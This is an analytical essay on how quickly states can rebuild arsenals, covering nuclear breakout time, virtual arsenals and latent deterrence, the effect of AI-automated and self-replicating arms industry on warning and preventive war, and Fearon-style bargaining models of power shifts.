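# Rearmament latency and breakout time when automated industry can rebuild arsenals quickly

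## What rearmament latency and breakout time mean

Rearmament latency is the time a state needs, after deciding to rearm, to field a militarily useful number of weapons it does not have. The state may have used up its stock in a war, given the weapons up under a treaty, or never built them. For most modern weapons, this takes years. Automated industry, meaning factories where AI and robots handle design, production and the building of more factories with little human labor, could cut it to months or weeks. A government and its rivals could then each scrap an arsenal and rebuild it in a few weeks.

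The 2026 US campaign against Iran is an example of rearmament latency. In 39 days, the United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles. Mark Cancian and Chris Park of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (2026) that the Tomahawk stock would not return to its prewar size until late 2030. Money is no longer the main obstacle. For JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, Cancian and Park count six months from the start of the budget year to a signed contract, 36 months from contract to first missile, and 11 more until the last of the batch arrives. The total is 53 months, even though the factory already seems to be producing JASSM at its surge rate.

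Simpler weapons can be delivered sooner. *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* (2026), by Jerry McGinn and A.J. Dilts of the same institute, compares two orders. The Pentagon signed an agreement for low-cost ground-launched cruise missiles in May 2026 and expects the first 1,000 in 2027, while a new order of Tomahawks takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. A state therefore has a different rearmament latency for each weapon.

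Most of the literature concerns nuclear weapons, where the usual term is nuclear latency, meaning the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them. In *Hedging Our Bets*, Whitlark and Mehta (2019) use the common technical test of whether a state has a working plant that can enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. They count 32 states that have met this test at some time. Ten of those built weapons, 17 had weapons programs but built none, and five had only energy programs. *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, a 2014 workshop report by Pilat, uses a broader definition that includes expertise, even tacit knowledge gained through practice.

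The political scientist Scott Sagan (2010) treats latency as a question of time in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, asking whether disarmed states could rearm "in five days, five weeks, five months, or five years". He also gives an example of how loose measures of latency can mislead. One data set scored states on factors such as nitric acid output and car and radio manufacturing, and did not treat bomb material as essential. It ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, when North Korea had already separated plutonium and was five years from its first nuclear test.

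A state's capability to build weapons is weak evidence of its intentions. Hedging means keeping the option to build or redeploy weapons without exercising it. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), a study of Iran, borrows the phrase "latency with intent" for this practice. Reconstitution means rebuilding an arsenal that a state reduced or dismantled. A virtual arsenal consists of parts, materials, factories and designs that the owner can turn into usable weapons within a set time. Jonathan Schell proposed this arrangement for the nuclear powers in 1984, as Matthew Fuhrmann recounts in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*.

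### Three clocks

Breakout means openly or secretly abandoning an arms limit to build what it forbids. The word also has a narrower technical sense, and Henderson (2021), in *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, notes that people often leave unclear which they mean. Breakout time uses the technical sense, and is the time a state needs to produce enough fissile material for one weapon. Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, sets the benchmark amount in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

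In May 2025, American military intelligence estimated Iran's breakout time at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). That estimate covers only the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Uranium leaves the centrifuges as a gas, and the state must still turn it into metal, cast and machine a core, and surround the core with explosives that compress it evenly. A State Department official estimated in 2022 that these remaining steps would take about a year. In 2023, General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, said "several months" without explaining his assumptions.

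One usable weapon is a long way from a militarily useful arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) notes that a state with a single untested bomb would depend entirely on it working the first time. A state that wanted several would need more fissile material, which would take longer and give inspectors more chances to notice. Robert Harney and colleagues tried to schedule the whole effort in 2006, from uranium ore concentrate to six finished weapons. Sagan reports that they arrived at 196 tasks, taking 338 weeks at a normal pace and 260 in a crash program. He doubts these figures because they assume American organizational competence, which would make them too short for many states, and American care over testing and reliability, which would make them too long.

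People often confuse these timelines. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries had the know-how for nuclear weapons, and that if they had the fissile material, the world would be relying on their good intentions. Sagan traces how the condition about fissile material disappeared. By 2005 Greenpeace was attributing to ElBaradei the view that 35 to 40 countries could build weapons "in several months". The mistake matters because it makes a military strike look more urgent than it is. In 2026 the arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis told Scientific American that there had been no evidence Iran was close to a weapon, although it held enough partly enriched uranium for ten weapons and could have enriched it to weapons grade within weeks.

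### The steps, and what limits each of them

Rearmament starts with a decision, which factories can't speed up. From at least 2022 until the strikes of June 2025, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about a week, yet American intelligence judged in 2025 that its leader had not restarted the weapons program. Legislatures and contract offices add further delay. The paperwork for the JASSM missile, for example, took six months.

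Materials are the next constraint, and labor seldom limits their supply. How fast a state can make fissile material depends on the number and efficiency of its centrifuges and on its stock of enriched uranium. In missile production, the constraint is suppliers. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that many of the materials and components for solid rocket motors come from only one or two companies or have long lead times. Adding workers at the missile plant would not make them arrive sooner.

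Production is the step where labor matters most, but only until a plant's tools are fully used. The Pentagon's "economical" rate for a missile line means one eight-hour shift, five days a week. A plant can run more shifts on the same tools if it hires people and clears its supply bottlenecks. Production of THAAD, an interceptor against ballistic missiles, seems to have reached the limit of its tools already, at 96 a year, and the maker's plan for 400 a year depends on new facilities and tooling. Automated industry would ease both the labor and tooling limits if robots could build the new plant as well as staff it.

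Assembly also takes skilled people, who are hard to find and keep. Lockheed Martin had trouble sustaining its workforce for a hypersonic missile it builds for the Navy, according to a report by Congress's audit office (DefenseScoop, 2026). Relatively inexperienced technicians struggled with instructions written like engineering specifications. Kits also arrived with parts missing, so workers borrowed from other kits and sometimes partly took missiles apart again. Robots might well solve the staffing problem, but missing parts would still delay assembly.

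The weapon then needs a delivery system. A nuclear warhead has to be small and light enough to fly on a ballistic missile, and states have usually needed several large test explosions to achieve this. AI could do much of the design work, but tests would still take time to prepare and carry out, and foreign intelligence services can see them. Finally, soldiers have to learn to use the new weapons. McGinn and Dilts observe that commanders need time to become as confident in new systems as they are in those they have used.

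Many of these steps can overlap, so the total time is closer to the longest chain of steps that must happen in order than to the sum of all the steps. The American estimate that Iran would need about a year for a weapon assumed that enrichment and bomb design would run side by side. Some steps have to wait for others, however, and Sagan points out that *Swords from Plowshares* (1977), by Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues, overlooked one such case. It estimated that states with a reactor would need four years to make a first bomb, the time to build a reprocessing plant, assuming all the weapon work would be done meanwhile. But nobody can make plutonium metal until the reprocessing plant is running. The same limit applies to automated factories. Speeding up a step that is not on the longest chain does not shorten the total, and a hundred times more labor will not divide rearmament latency by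 a hundred if the wait is for fissile material, a test or a vote.

### The lead and the warning

Suppose that two rivals, A and B, have both given up some weapon, and A secretly starts to rebuild. Call A's rearmament time *a* and B's *b*. Let *d* be the detection delay: the time between the start of A's rearmament and the moment B has noticed it and decided to respond. A has its weapons at time *a*. B starts at time *d* and has its own at *d + b*. The lead, the period in which A has the weapons and B does not, is the difference:

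$$\text{lead} = d + b - a$$

B's warning is the time between its decision to respond and the day A has its weapons:

$$\text{warning} = a - d$$

The numbers below are invented, in weeks, for one pair of rivals with slow factories and one with fast ones.

| | Slow factories | Fast factories |
|---|---|---|
| A's rearmament time | 52 | 3 |
| B's rearmament time | 60 | 4 |
| Detection delay | 8 | 8 |
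| A has its weapons | week 52 | week 3 |
| B has its weapons | week 68 | week 12 |
| A's lead | 16 | 9 |
| B learns of it | 44 weeks before A has its weapons | 5 weeks after A has its weapons |

Fast factories can shorten A's lead and also remove B's warning. Here they cut the time B goes without weapons from 16 weeks to 9, which looks safer if only the lead is considered. But with slow factories, B knows what is coming for 44 weeks while A is still unarmed, and can use that time to protest, impose sanctions, start its own program or threaten an attack. With fast factories, B finds out only after the arsenal exists.

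The lead has two parts, the detection delay and the difference between the two rearmament times. As factories speed up, the difference shrinks toward zero and the lead becomes little more than the detection delay (8 of the 9 weeks in the example). That makes faster detection far more valuable. If B in the fast case noticed and decided within two weeks instead of eight, A's lead would fall to 3 weeks and B would have a week of warning. Faster factories for B would also shorten the lead, but would give B no warning.

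The formula treats arming as a single moment, but factories keep producing during the lead. A plant that makes 10 missiles a week adds 160 in a 16-week lead, and one that makes 100 a week adds 900 in a 9-week lead, so a shorter lead can leave B further behind in missiles.

The choice of duration for *a* also matters. In the Iranian estimates, breakout time is about a week and the time to a usable weapon is about a year. If detection took 8 weeks, the warning would come about 7 weeks after breakout but about 44 weeks before a usable weapon.

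Nuclear inspectors already work by a rule of this kind. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need 7 to 10 days to make the metal parts of a bomb from highly enriched uranium metal, and 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium. Those estimates determine how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a diversion, so the agency is trying to keep *d* below *a*. It can do so only where it has access. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described a plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before but that inspectors had still not seen by November 2026, so they could not check what was happening inside.

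### Preventive war, preemption and the evidence

A rival's rearmament can provoke two kinds of attack. Preventive war aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while preemption responds to a belief that the rival is about to attack. Governments tend to call preventive attacks preemptive because preemption is much easier to justify. The Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025 fit the definition of prevention because Iran had no nuclear weapon and American intelligence agencies had judged that it was not building one.

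Fast factories increase the pressure to attack early and make crises less stable. With 44 weeks of warning, B can wait to see whether A is arming before it considers a preventive attack. If B has no warning, it can attack in time only by acting before A has decided to rearm, and the factories it attacks might be making tractors. In a crisis, each side also has to consider whether the other has already begun rearming. Crisis stability, a situation in which neither side gains by striking or mobilizing first, is harder to maintain when three weeks of unnoticed work can decide who has weapons.

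If every state can rearm within weeks, none might gain much by attacking or cheating, and all could live with far fewer weapons. But states might also race to be ready first, or bomb their rivals' factories before they start making weapons.

The historical record can't settle which is right, because no state has a fully automated arsenal and none has rebuilt a banned one in a few weeks. The closest historical cases each differ from this scenario in an important way. States that hedge with enrichment plants have stayed close to having a bomb for decades, but fissile material is an unusual bottleneck and there are only a few dozen such states to study. The European armies of July 1914 could mobilize in days, but with weapons they already had. The naval powers of the 1920s and 1930s accepted treaty limits while keeping shipyards that could build beyond them, but a battleship took years to build.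 Formal models can take any speed as an input, and engineers can estimate how fast robot factories might grow, but neither can show how frightened governments would behave.

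## The strategic argument: can the capacity to build weapons deter?

When only one country had the bomb, strategists proposed that the ability to build weapons might discourage cheating, or even an attack, with no weapons in existence. They reasoned that if one state can quickly build a forbidden weapon, so can its rivals, so a state that cheats gains only a short lead. People have argued about this since 1946, mostly about nuclear weapons and mostly without data.

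### From seizable plants to virtual arsenals

In March 1946, a board of advisers to the US State Department proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international Atomic Development Authority. The board's plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Under it, no nation would legally own bombs, bomb material or the plants to make them. But a country could seize the Authority's plants on its soil, and a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. The board therefore proposed spreading the plants among the main powers, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others could do the same and would not fall behind. The United States took a version of the plan to the United Nations, where it failed.

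Christopher Ford, formerly the Bush administration's envoy on nuclear nonproliferation, traces the later history in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010). The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn argued in 1960 that a "mobilization base", meaning factories and plans ready for a quick build-up, might be most valuable under an arms treaty. In 1984 he explained that a country able to respond quickly to a violation can accept a treaty with some loopholes, and that a rival has less reason to cheat if it expects a fast, expensive arms race as the penalty. Kahn had in mind treaties that left both sides with large arsenals, and he was much more pessimistic about a world with none.

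Jonathan Schell extended the idea to a world without nuclear weapons in *The Abolition* (1984). He wanted to get rid of the weapons without first founding a world government, which he saw no prospect of. Schell thought abolition could work because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make the bomb. A state that secretly built an arsenal would provoke others to build theirs, and the world would be back in the balance of terror it had left. His treaty would therefore permit and regulate preparations for making weapons, keeping each power at a defined level of readiness. He compared statesmen in such a world to chess players who have become good enough to call off a game four moves before checkmate instead of two. Statesmen would gain time, because a false alarm can't start a nuclear war within minutes if nobody has an assembled warhead.

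Later proposals differ in how much they would take apart. Michael Mazarr, who wrote on virtual arsenals from 1995 and edited the main collection of essays on them in 1997, envisaged partly dismantling weapons by taking warheads off their missiles, so that a state could rebuild a few dozen within days or weeks. Under a 1993 proposal from RAND, an American defense research institute, the major powers would have kept a few weapons and the ability to rebuild hundreds, or even one or two thousand, within months. States with stored components could rearm much sooner than states with only factories. Automated industry would narrow that difference, because a state could rearm at something like the speed Mazarr described without storing any components.

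### A race that the winner could end

The economist Thomas Schelling first criticized the idea in 1962 and did so again in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). Switzerland doesn't really have an army, he says, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He argues that what matters about a country's nuclear status is likewise how many weapons it could have by what date. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, and he guesses that India, which has built them before, might need a few weeks or less. Since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, he expects responsible governments to hide some and to assume that others have done so.

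If a major war broke out or looked likely, every former nuclear power would have to assume that the others had begun to rebuild, so it would begin too. The first to finish could bomb its enemy's laboratories and plants while the enemy still had no weapons. It could also threaten to do this unless the enemy let in inspectors, or attack the enemy's leaders and demand surrender. Each of these would be in the interest of self-defense, and Schelling concludes that "the urge to preempt would dominate". Other skeptics compare the race to the mobilizations of July 1914.

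Schelling mentions one gentler possibility, a crash "rearmament agreement" under which all sides would build small arsenals, watched by the inspectors who had verified disarmament. Writing for Brookings in 2012, O'Hanlon argued that an abolition treaty would need clear rules for how major powers might rearm after a violation. Such rules are useful only if governments detect the violation in time to apply them.

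Mazarr thought the race would be less dangerous than this, because states were unlikely to adopt doctrines that called for launching weapons as they reassembled them. Ford sees no basis for this confidence, since the winner would have a strong reason to strike, whatever its doctrine, unless the loser's plants could survive. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems, argued instead that some forces would return to readiness early in a crisis. He thought these forces, together with inactive weapons that no enemy could destroy, would make the rest of the race more stable. Ford thinks this concedes the argument, because if weapons on alert calm a crisis, there is little reason to dismantle them.

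That is a good answer to the claim that virtual arsenals are safer in a crisis, but a weaker answer to Schell. Ready weapons could make crises calmer and still cause an accident at other times, and a government might reasonably accept more dangerous crises in exchange for greater safety over decades. But Blair's reply assumes that the inactive weapons are invulnerable, and Mazarr's needs much the same assumption to answer Ford's criticism. Both therefore depend on whether the loser's capacity to rearm can survive an attack.

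### Would disarmed states want to race?

In a reply to Schelling, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, disputes that every major power could take part. It argues that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to a weapon, and that they would not have disarmed without first improving their relations. This may well be true, but it gives up the main advantage Schell claimed for abolition, that it could work between states that still distrust each other. James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, notes in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* (2016) that virtual deterrence appeals to the same self-help reasoning that people normally use to argue against disarmament. He asks under what conditions states would have little incentive to rearm merely because an adversary might.

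Deterrence through the capacity to build weapons depends partly on nobody being able to do much with a head start. Because A's lead over B is *d + b − a*, both can feel safe only if detection is quick and the two rearmament times are nearly equal. Mazarr called unequal reaction times perhaps the most serious challenge, and worried that dictatorships would rearm faster than democracies, whose legislatures can obstruct it. Ford reports an example that Acton, Edward Ifft and John McLaughlin gave in 2010. Russia regularly remakes its warheads, while the United States has mostly maintained old ones, so Russia can probably make far more plutonium cores a year.

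A treaty could try to equalize how fast states can rearm, but Ford finds it very hard to imagine how, since it would have to cover secret warhead designs and military procedures and keep up with new technology. States would also compete to become faster. Kahn had used the M-60 tank to illustrate what preparing for speed would mean. The best way to make its turret was to cast it in one piece, which only a few foundries could do. A country that expected to mobilize would do better with a turret in several pieces that almost any foundry could cast, even though the tank would be slightly worse.

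Quick detection is also difficult because the delay includes the time a government takes to admit what it has seen, which faster factories do not shorten. David Kay, an arms inspector, observed that governments often avoid finding violations when a finding would force hard choices on them, and gave the example of Allied inspectors who ignored German violations of the Versailles treaty. A virtual arsenal makes the choice harder. Peter Wilson, one of the RAND researchers, wondered which American president would restart weapons production if doing so would prompt countries all over the world to start theirs.

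### Hidden stocks and quick land grabs

Kahn's main objection to total disarmament was that small violations matter most when neither side is supposed to have any weapons. If two rivals have 1,000 warheads each and one hides 20 more, its advantage is 2 percent. If both have agreed to have none, hiding 20 gives it a monopoly. Each side would therefore hide some in case the other had. Kahn also feared that a side with a big enough lead might think it was performing "a great public service" by stopping its opponent, since that was the most reliable way to stop the arms race.

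Schell's answer was missile defense. A cheat could build only a small, untested force in secret, and its victims could counter it with large defenses they had tested openly. Ford, who made a similar case for the Bush administration in 2007, still thinks defenses could gain time. But the cheat may have defenses too, and these would work best against the small arsenals its victims rebuild first. Harald Müller, a German arms-control scholar, suggested keeping each country's defenses well below the combined missile forces the others could assemble. This would deter a cheat only if it expected the others to rearm and act together.

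The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz rejected Schell's premise. He wrote that factories cannot deter factories from producing: "Only the products of factories can serve as instruments of deterrence." His example was the "Hamburg grab", a Cold War worry in which an attacker seizes a city and then stops. By the time the victim has rebuilt its bombs, it has to threaten nuclear war to recover something it has already lost, and the attacker may not believe the threat. The attacker need not build any nuclear weapons until the victim does. Experts at the American weapons laboratories told Ford that an aggressor might plan a war to end before its victim could finish rearming.

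Faster production weakens this objection more than any of the others. The objection's force depends on how the time *b* that the victim needs to rearm compares with the time the attacker needs to take what it wants. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* notes that Germany and the Soviet Union took Poland in a little over a month in 1939. A victim that needs 60 weeks could not rearm in time to resist such a campaign, while one that needs four would have its weapons at about the time the fighting ended, if it still held its factories. Neither could rearm in time to stop an attacker from taking a city in two days.

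Ford points out that threatening to match a rival's nuclear rearmament deters only a state that wants the advantage of being the only one with nuclear weapons. A country that fears its neighbor's much stronger army might prefer a world in which everyone has nuclear weapons again, since its own bomb would protect it from that army.

### Plants that survive attack

Schell insisted that no first strike should be able to destroy a nation's capacity to rearm. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz think modern tunneling makes this feasible, because the necessary equipment can be buried deep and spread out. Ford replies that the whole rearmament system has to survive. To eliminate a missile on a patrolling submarine, an enemy has to find and destroy the missile or the submarine. If the warhead is in pieces, the missile in storage and the submarine at a pier, the enemy can keep the missile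 out of use by hitting any one of the assembly site, the missile store, the loading equipment or the port. Schelling calls this a perverse kind of dispersal, because it gives the attacker more places where one hit is enough.

In a hypothetical case where rebuilding needs six steps, each with a 90 percent chance of surviving an attack, all six survive only about 53 percent of the time. If a state instead has six finished weapons in six places, each with only a 50 percent chance of surviving, at least one survives 98 percent of the time. Duplicate plants would improve the odds of rebuilding, but they cost money and give inspectors more to watch. Inspection also makes the plants more vulnerable, since an accurate list of them is also a list of targets. Mazarr conceded that verification and survivability "trade off fairly directly" and doubted that anyone could resolve the conflict.

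Ford (2010), in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, leaves open whether production capacity could ever keep a world without nuclear weapons stable, but thinks it can already replace part of the reserve stocks that nuclear powers keep as insurance. He also distinguishes capacity that a state deliberately maintains for rearmament from capacity that is a by-product of civilian nuclear technology. The by-product kind will exist regardless, so states have to live with its dangers even if they reject weaponless deterrence as a policy.

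### Deterrence by an unarmed state

Most of this debate imagines a world in which everyone has disarmed. Matthew Fuhrmann, whose book is the fullest current statement of the theory, asks what an unarmed state can gain from its nuclear capacity while other states keep their arsenals. Fuhrmann distinguishes three mechanisms by the threat that each involves:

- In deterrence by proliferation, the state threatens to build nuclear weapons if others harm its interests. In 1977 a Yugoslav general warned that his country would do so if anyone attacked it, and added that whether this happened depended "least of all on Yugoslavia".
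- In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to build a bomb during the war and then use it. Japan could have had a crude device within a year, according to a 1999 American intelligence estimate, and an enemy has to consider this even if Japan never mentions it.
- In deterrence by doubt, the enemy isn't sure that the state is still unarmed. During the Gulf War of 1991 the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might have a nuclear device. Iraq had in fact begun a crash program to build one by April 1991, and the war ended in February.

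Punishment that comes late is easier to ignore. The attacker may not think that far ahead, may expect to stop the bomb in time, or may care less about a cost that falls on a later government. Fuhrmann gives no formula, but one inequality captures most of the argument for deterrence by proliferation. The threat works if

$$G < (p - q)\,\delta^{t}\,C$$

Here *G* is the attacker's expected gain, and *C* is the attacker's loss if the defender had the bomb. The defender arms with probability *p* if attacked and with probability *q* if left alone. Arming takes *t* years, and the attacker multiplies future losses by a factor *δ* < 1 for each year of delay.

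Fuhrmann's three conditions for success each change part of this inequality. The defender needs a plant that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and its rivals have to know about it. Having the plant shortens *t* and raises *p*, because the attacker has less time to prevent the bomb. The stakes for the defender must also be high, because building a bomb is expensive, may bring sanctions and is a threat that a country can carry out only once. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, nobody had reason to think that Japan would go nuclear over it, so *p* was close to zero. The defender must also show restraint, which keeps *q* low. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.1, an attack raises the chance of a new nuclear rival by 70 percentage points. If the defender is racing for the bomb anyway and *q* rises to 0.7, an attack adds only 10 points, and the attacker has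 little reason to hold back.

Restraint makes deterrence by doubt harder, because a state that convinces everyone it has no bomb also removes the fear that it might. For deterrence by delayed attack, *C* is the damage from a nuclear strike, which is so great that discounting hardly matters. Deterrence then depends on whether the defender can finish a bomb before it loses the war, and whether it would dare to use one.

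For the capacity to build weapons to deter, rivals also have to be thinking about it. In the early 1980s, according to Fuhrmann, Argentina and Belgium could have built a bomb in about the same time. Other governments worried about Argentina, which was working on enrichment, but not about Belgium, which had closed its plutonium plant in 1974.

Without data, an argument like this can show what deterrence requires and identify claims that skip a step, such as the claim that nobody will cheat because everyone can respond. It can't estimate *p* or show whether a leader who had just won the race would strike. Mazarr and Ford disagree about this last point, and neither could cite a case. Fuhrmann therefore uses statistical tests and case histories, though these come from a world in which some states have kept nuclear weapons throughout.

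### When factories build factories

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland asked in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) what would happen if arms production became self-replicating. He was mainly concerned with molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build products from individual molecules and copy themselves, but he expected a military industry fully automated by AI to create the same danger. Such an industry could in principle build more of itself, although its copying cycle would probably be much slower than an assembler's.

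Copying makes a late start far more costly. Gubrud imagines assemblers that might copy themselves every fifteen minutes, so that each lost generation leaves a country with roughly half its rival's forces. In general, if both sides' industries double every *τ* weeks and B starts *d* weeks after A, then A has

$$2^{d/\tau}$$

times as much as B for as long as both keep doubling. Take a delay of eight weeks. If industry doubles once a year, A is ahead by about 11 percent. If it doubles every eight weeks, A has twice as much, and if it doubles every two weeks, sixteen times as much. With a fixed set of factories that do not multiply, the same delay matters less and less, and after a year A has made only about 1.2 times as much as B. So the pressure to start first comes mainly from growth. A country could have very fast missile factories and face little of it, provided that the factories could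 not quickly build more factories.

The race slows only when both sides begin to run out of materials and energy. The latecomer could then catch up, but Gubrud thinks an advantage of a few to one might already be enough for a successful first strike. A country that knows it has fewer resources has a reason to start early and in secret, and then to attack before it loses its lead. A stronger country that sees a rival growing fast has a reason to attack before the rival catches up.

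All this assumes that industry would double at a steady rate. Gubrud wrote that people, not materials or technology, set the scale of arms production. For missiles in 2026 that is only partly true, because the supply of rocket motors also limits production. A robot workforce could build the missing supplier plants too, so he may be right over a span of years. In the first few weeks, which matter most for a surprise build-up, existing stocks of parts and materials would probably limit production.

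Gubrud also argues that states would not keep small arsenals for long when they could cheaply have enormous ones. They might add weapons cautiously at first, but rivals would respond, and soon each would be doubling its forces at little cost. He thinks it very unlikely that actual production would stay orders of magnitude below potential production for long, unless an international agreement held states back.

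The nuclear record counts against this as a general rule, and some of the evidence is in Gubrud's own paper. He notes that the superpowers could have built several times more nuclear weapons without an intolerable burden on their economies, and that in 1997 none of the five declared nuclear powers was building anything close to what it could. Another 22 states had nuclear latency but never built a bomb. However, nuclear weapons may be a special case. A country that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains little from another thousand warheads, whereas another thousand drones could still decide a battle if the enemy has as many. Gubrud similarly writes that nuclear weapons produced a stalemate and that automated arms production would not. If he is right, restraint would depend more on treaties than it did with nuclear weapons.

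### Which steps depend on the bomb

Some parts of the argument would apply to any weapon that factories could produce quickly, and others work only because a single nuclear weapon can destroy a city.

| Step in the argument | Nuclear weapons | Conventional weapons from automated factories |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can match a build-up | Yes, if they can get fissile material | Yes, if their industry is about as fast |
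| Late punishment still frightens an attacker | Yes, even a year later | Much less |
| A small hidden stock is decisive | Yes, if nobody else has any | Only if it is large compared with what rivals can build during the lead |
| The first to finish can disarm the other | Perhaps with a few bombs | Only with many accurate weapons |
| Rivals notice the capacity | Yes, from an active enrichment or plutonium program | Perhaps not, since the same factories make civilian goods |
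| Fear of radioactive contamination protects the plants | To some extent | No |

Conventional weapons that arrive months after an invasion can't punish the attacker on the scale of a nuclear strike. They can deter it only if it expects them to arrive in time to defeat the invasion, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Rearmament latency therefore matters even more than in the nuclear case. An invader may still fear a country that can build a nuclear bomb in a year, but if it expects to win in a month, it probably won't be deterred by missiles that take a year to build.

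A state would risk less by threatening to rearm with conventional weapons than with nuclear ones. A state that builds nuclear weapons breaks a strong international norm and is unlikely to give them up again. South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. A state could build 5,000 conventional missiles in a crisis and scrap them afterwards. A threat to do so would be easier to believe than a nuclear threat, and the state could repeat it, but rivals would fear it less.

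It is hard to say whether automated industry would survive an attack better than nuclear plants. An attacker might have to destroy hundreds of ordinary factories instead of a handful of special ones, but the ordinary factories could all depend on a few power stations or chip plants. The more widely a country spreads its capacity through its civilian economy, the closer a preventive strike comes to an attack on the whole economy. That might discourage a cautious rival, but a frightened one might attack on a much larger scale.

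A state with automated factories would also find it harder to demonstrate restraint. A nuclear-capable state can reassure others by not testing bomb explosives or preparing a test site, because that work has no civilian purpose. General-purpose factories could switch to weapons with little visible preparation, especially if the designs were already on file. In Ford's terms, their capacity to make weapons would be a by-product that no government could give up without giving up the industry.

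The 1972 convention on biological weapons bans them even though the technology is widespread, and some defenders of virtual arsenals, including Acton, have cited it as a hopeful precedent. Ford is not reassured, because the convention has no system of verification or enforcement and some member states have kept secret programs. He doubts that nuclear powers or disarmament advocates would accept a ban on nuclear weapons on those terms.

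## Bargaining models of rapid power shifts and preventive war

Formal models can show what a leader would have to believe about power, time and the losses from war for a strike to make sense, but not whether the winner of a rearmament race would strike. Most of these models start from a puzzle. War destroys things that both sides value, so some division of the stakes should leave both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that rational states miss such deals for two main reasons. They may hide their strength or resolve to bargain harder, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

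Preventive war comes from a lack of trust that political scientists call a commitment problem. Suppose state A is growing stronger than state B. A could promise not to demand more once it is stronger, but no higher authority will hold it to the promise. B can foresee this and may fight while it still has a good chance of winning, even if both states know each other's strength and intentions perfectly. Fearon stresses that B may fight even if it does not expect A to attack later, because it fears the peace it would have to accept.

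### When a declining state fights

Let A and B divide benefits worth 1 a year, such as territory or influence. Each year A proposes a split, and B accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins the war takes everything from then on. B would win with probability *p₁* if it fought this year and *p₂* if it fought in any later year. It values next year's benefits at a fraction *δ* of this year's, so an income of 1 a year forever is worth 1/(1 − *δ*) today. War costs B the equivalent of *c* a year from then on. Fighting now is therefore worth

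$$\frac{p_1 - c}{1-\delta}$$

If B accepts instead, the most A can give it this year is everything, or 1. From next year A will offer only enough to stop B from fighting, which is *p₂ − c* a year. Peace is worth at most

$$1 + \frac{\delta\,(p_2 - c)}{1-\delta}$$

B fights if the first amount is larger. Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

$$\delta\,(p_1 - p_2) > (1-\delta)(1 - p_1 + c)$$

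The left side is what B loses by letting its power fall. The right side is the most A can give B in return for waiting, in the one year before A's promises lose their value. Fearon writes the same condition in terms of A's chances of winning and a one-time cost of war.

In this example, *δ* = 0.9, *p₁* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.1, so war costs B one full year's benefits. B's chance of winning falls by 0.3 in total, either at once or in ten equal steps.

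| | Fall in one year | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in B's chance of winning, per year | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| B's loss from waiting a year | 0.27 | 0.027 |
| The most A can pay for waiting | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Share of the first year's benefits that would satisfy B | 3.3 | 0.87 |
| Result | War | Peace |

The total decline is the same in both columns, so only its speed determines whether A can offer B enough to avoid war. In the fast case, A would have to give B more than three times the total benefits available. In the slow case, A gives B 0.87 of the benefits in the first year, a little less each year after that, and 0.3 once the decline is over.

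With these numbers, peace lasts only if an even decline takes at least seven years, which is much longer than most rearmament takes. If a build-up shifted the odds this much, 52 weeks would be far too fast, and so would the four years or so that the United States needs to rebuild its Tomahawk stock. Automated factories therefore don't create the motive for preventive war in this model, because slow factories already rearm a country fast enough to create it.

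The prospect of a very costly war can keep the peace even when power shifts suddenly. In the one-year case, B stays at peace if fighting would cost it at least six years' benefits. A would gain by rising more slowly. If its power jumps in one year, there is a war, which is worth 3 to A minus its own costs. If the same rise took ten years, A would get 4 and there would be no war. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to limit or give away sources of its strength. He compares this to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

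### Short leads and windows of vulnerability

In Fearon's model the rising state, A, makes all the offers, so it keeps whatever both sides save by avoiding war. If the states are very patient, almost any sudden shift in power then leads to war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a more general condition, that states fight when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the savings from peace. In Powell's example of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings, so it has less reason to fight. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, patient states fight only when the rising state's chance of winning jumps by more than 0.25. A fast rearmament that changes the odds only slightly therefore does not lead to war in this example.

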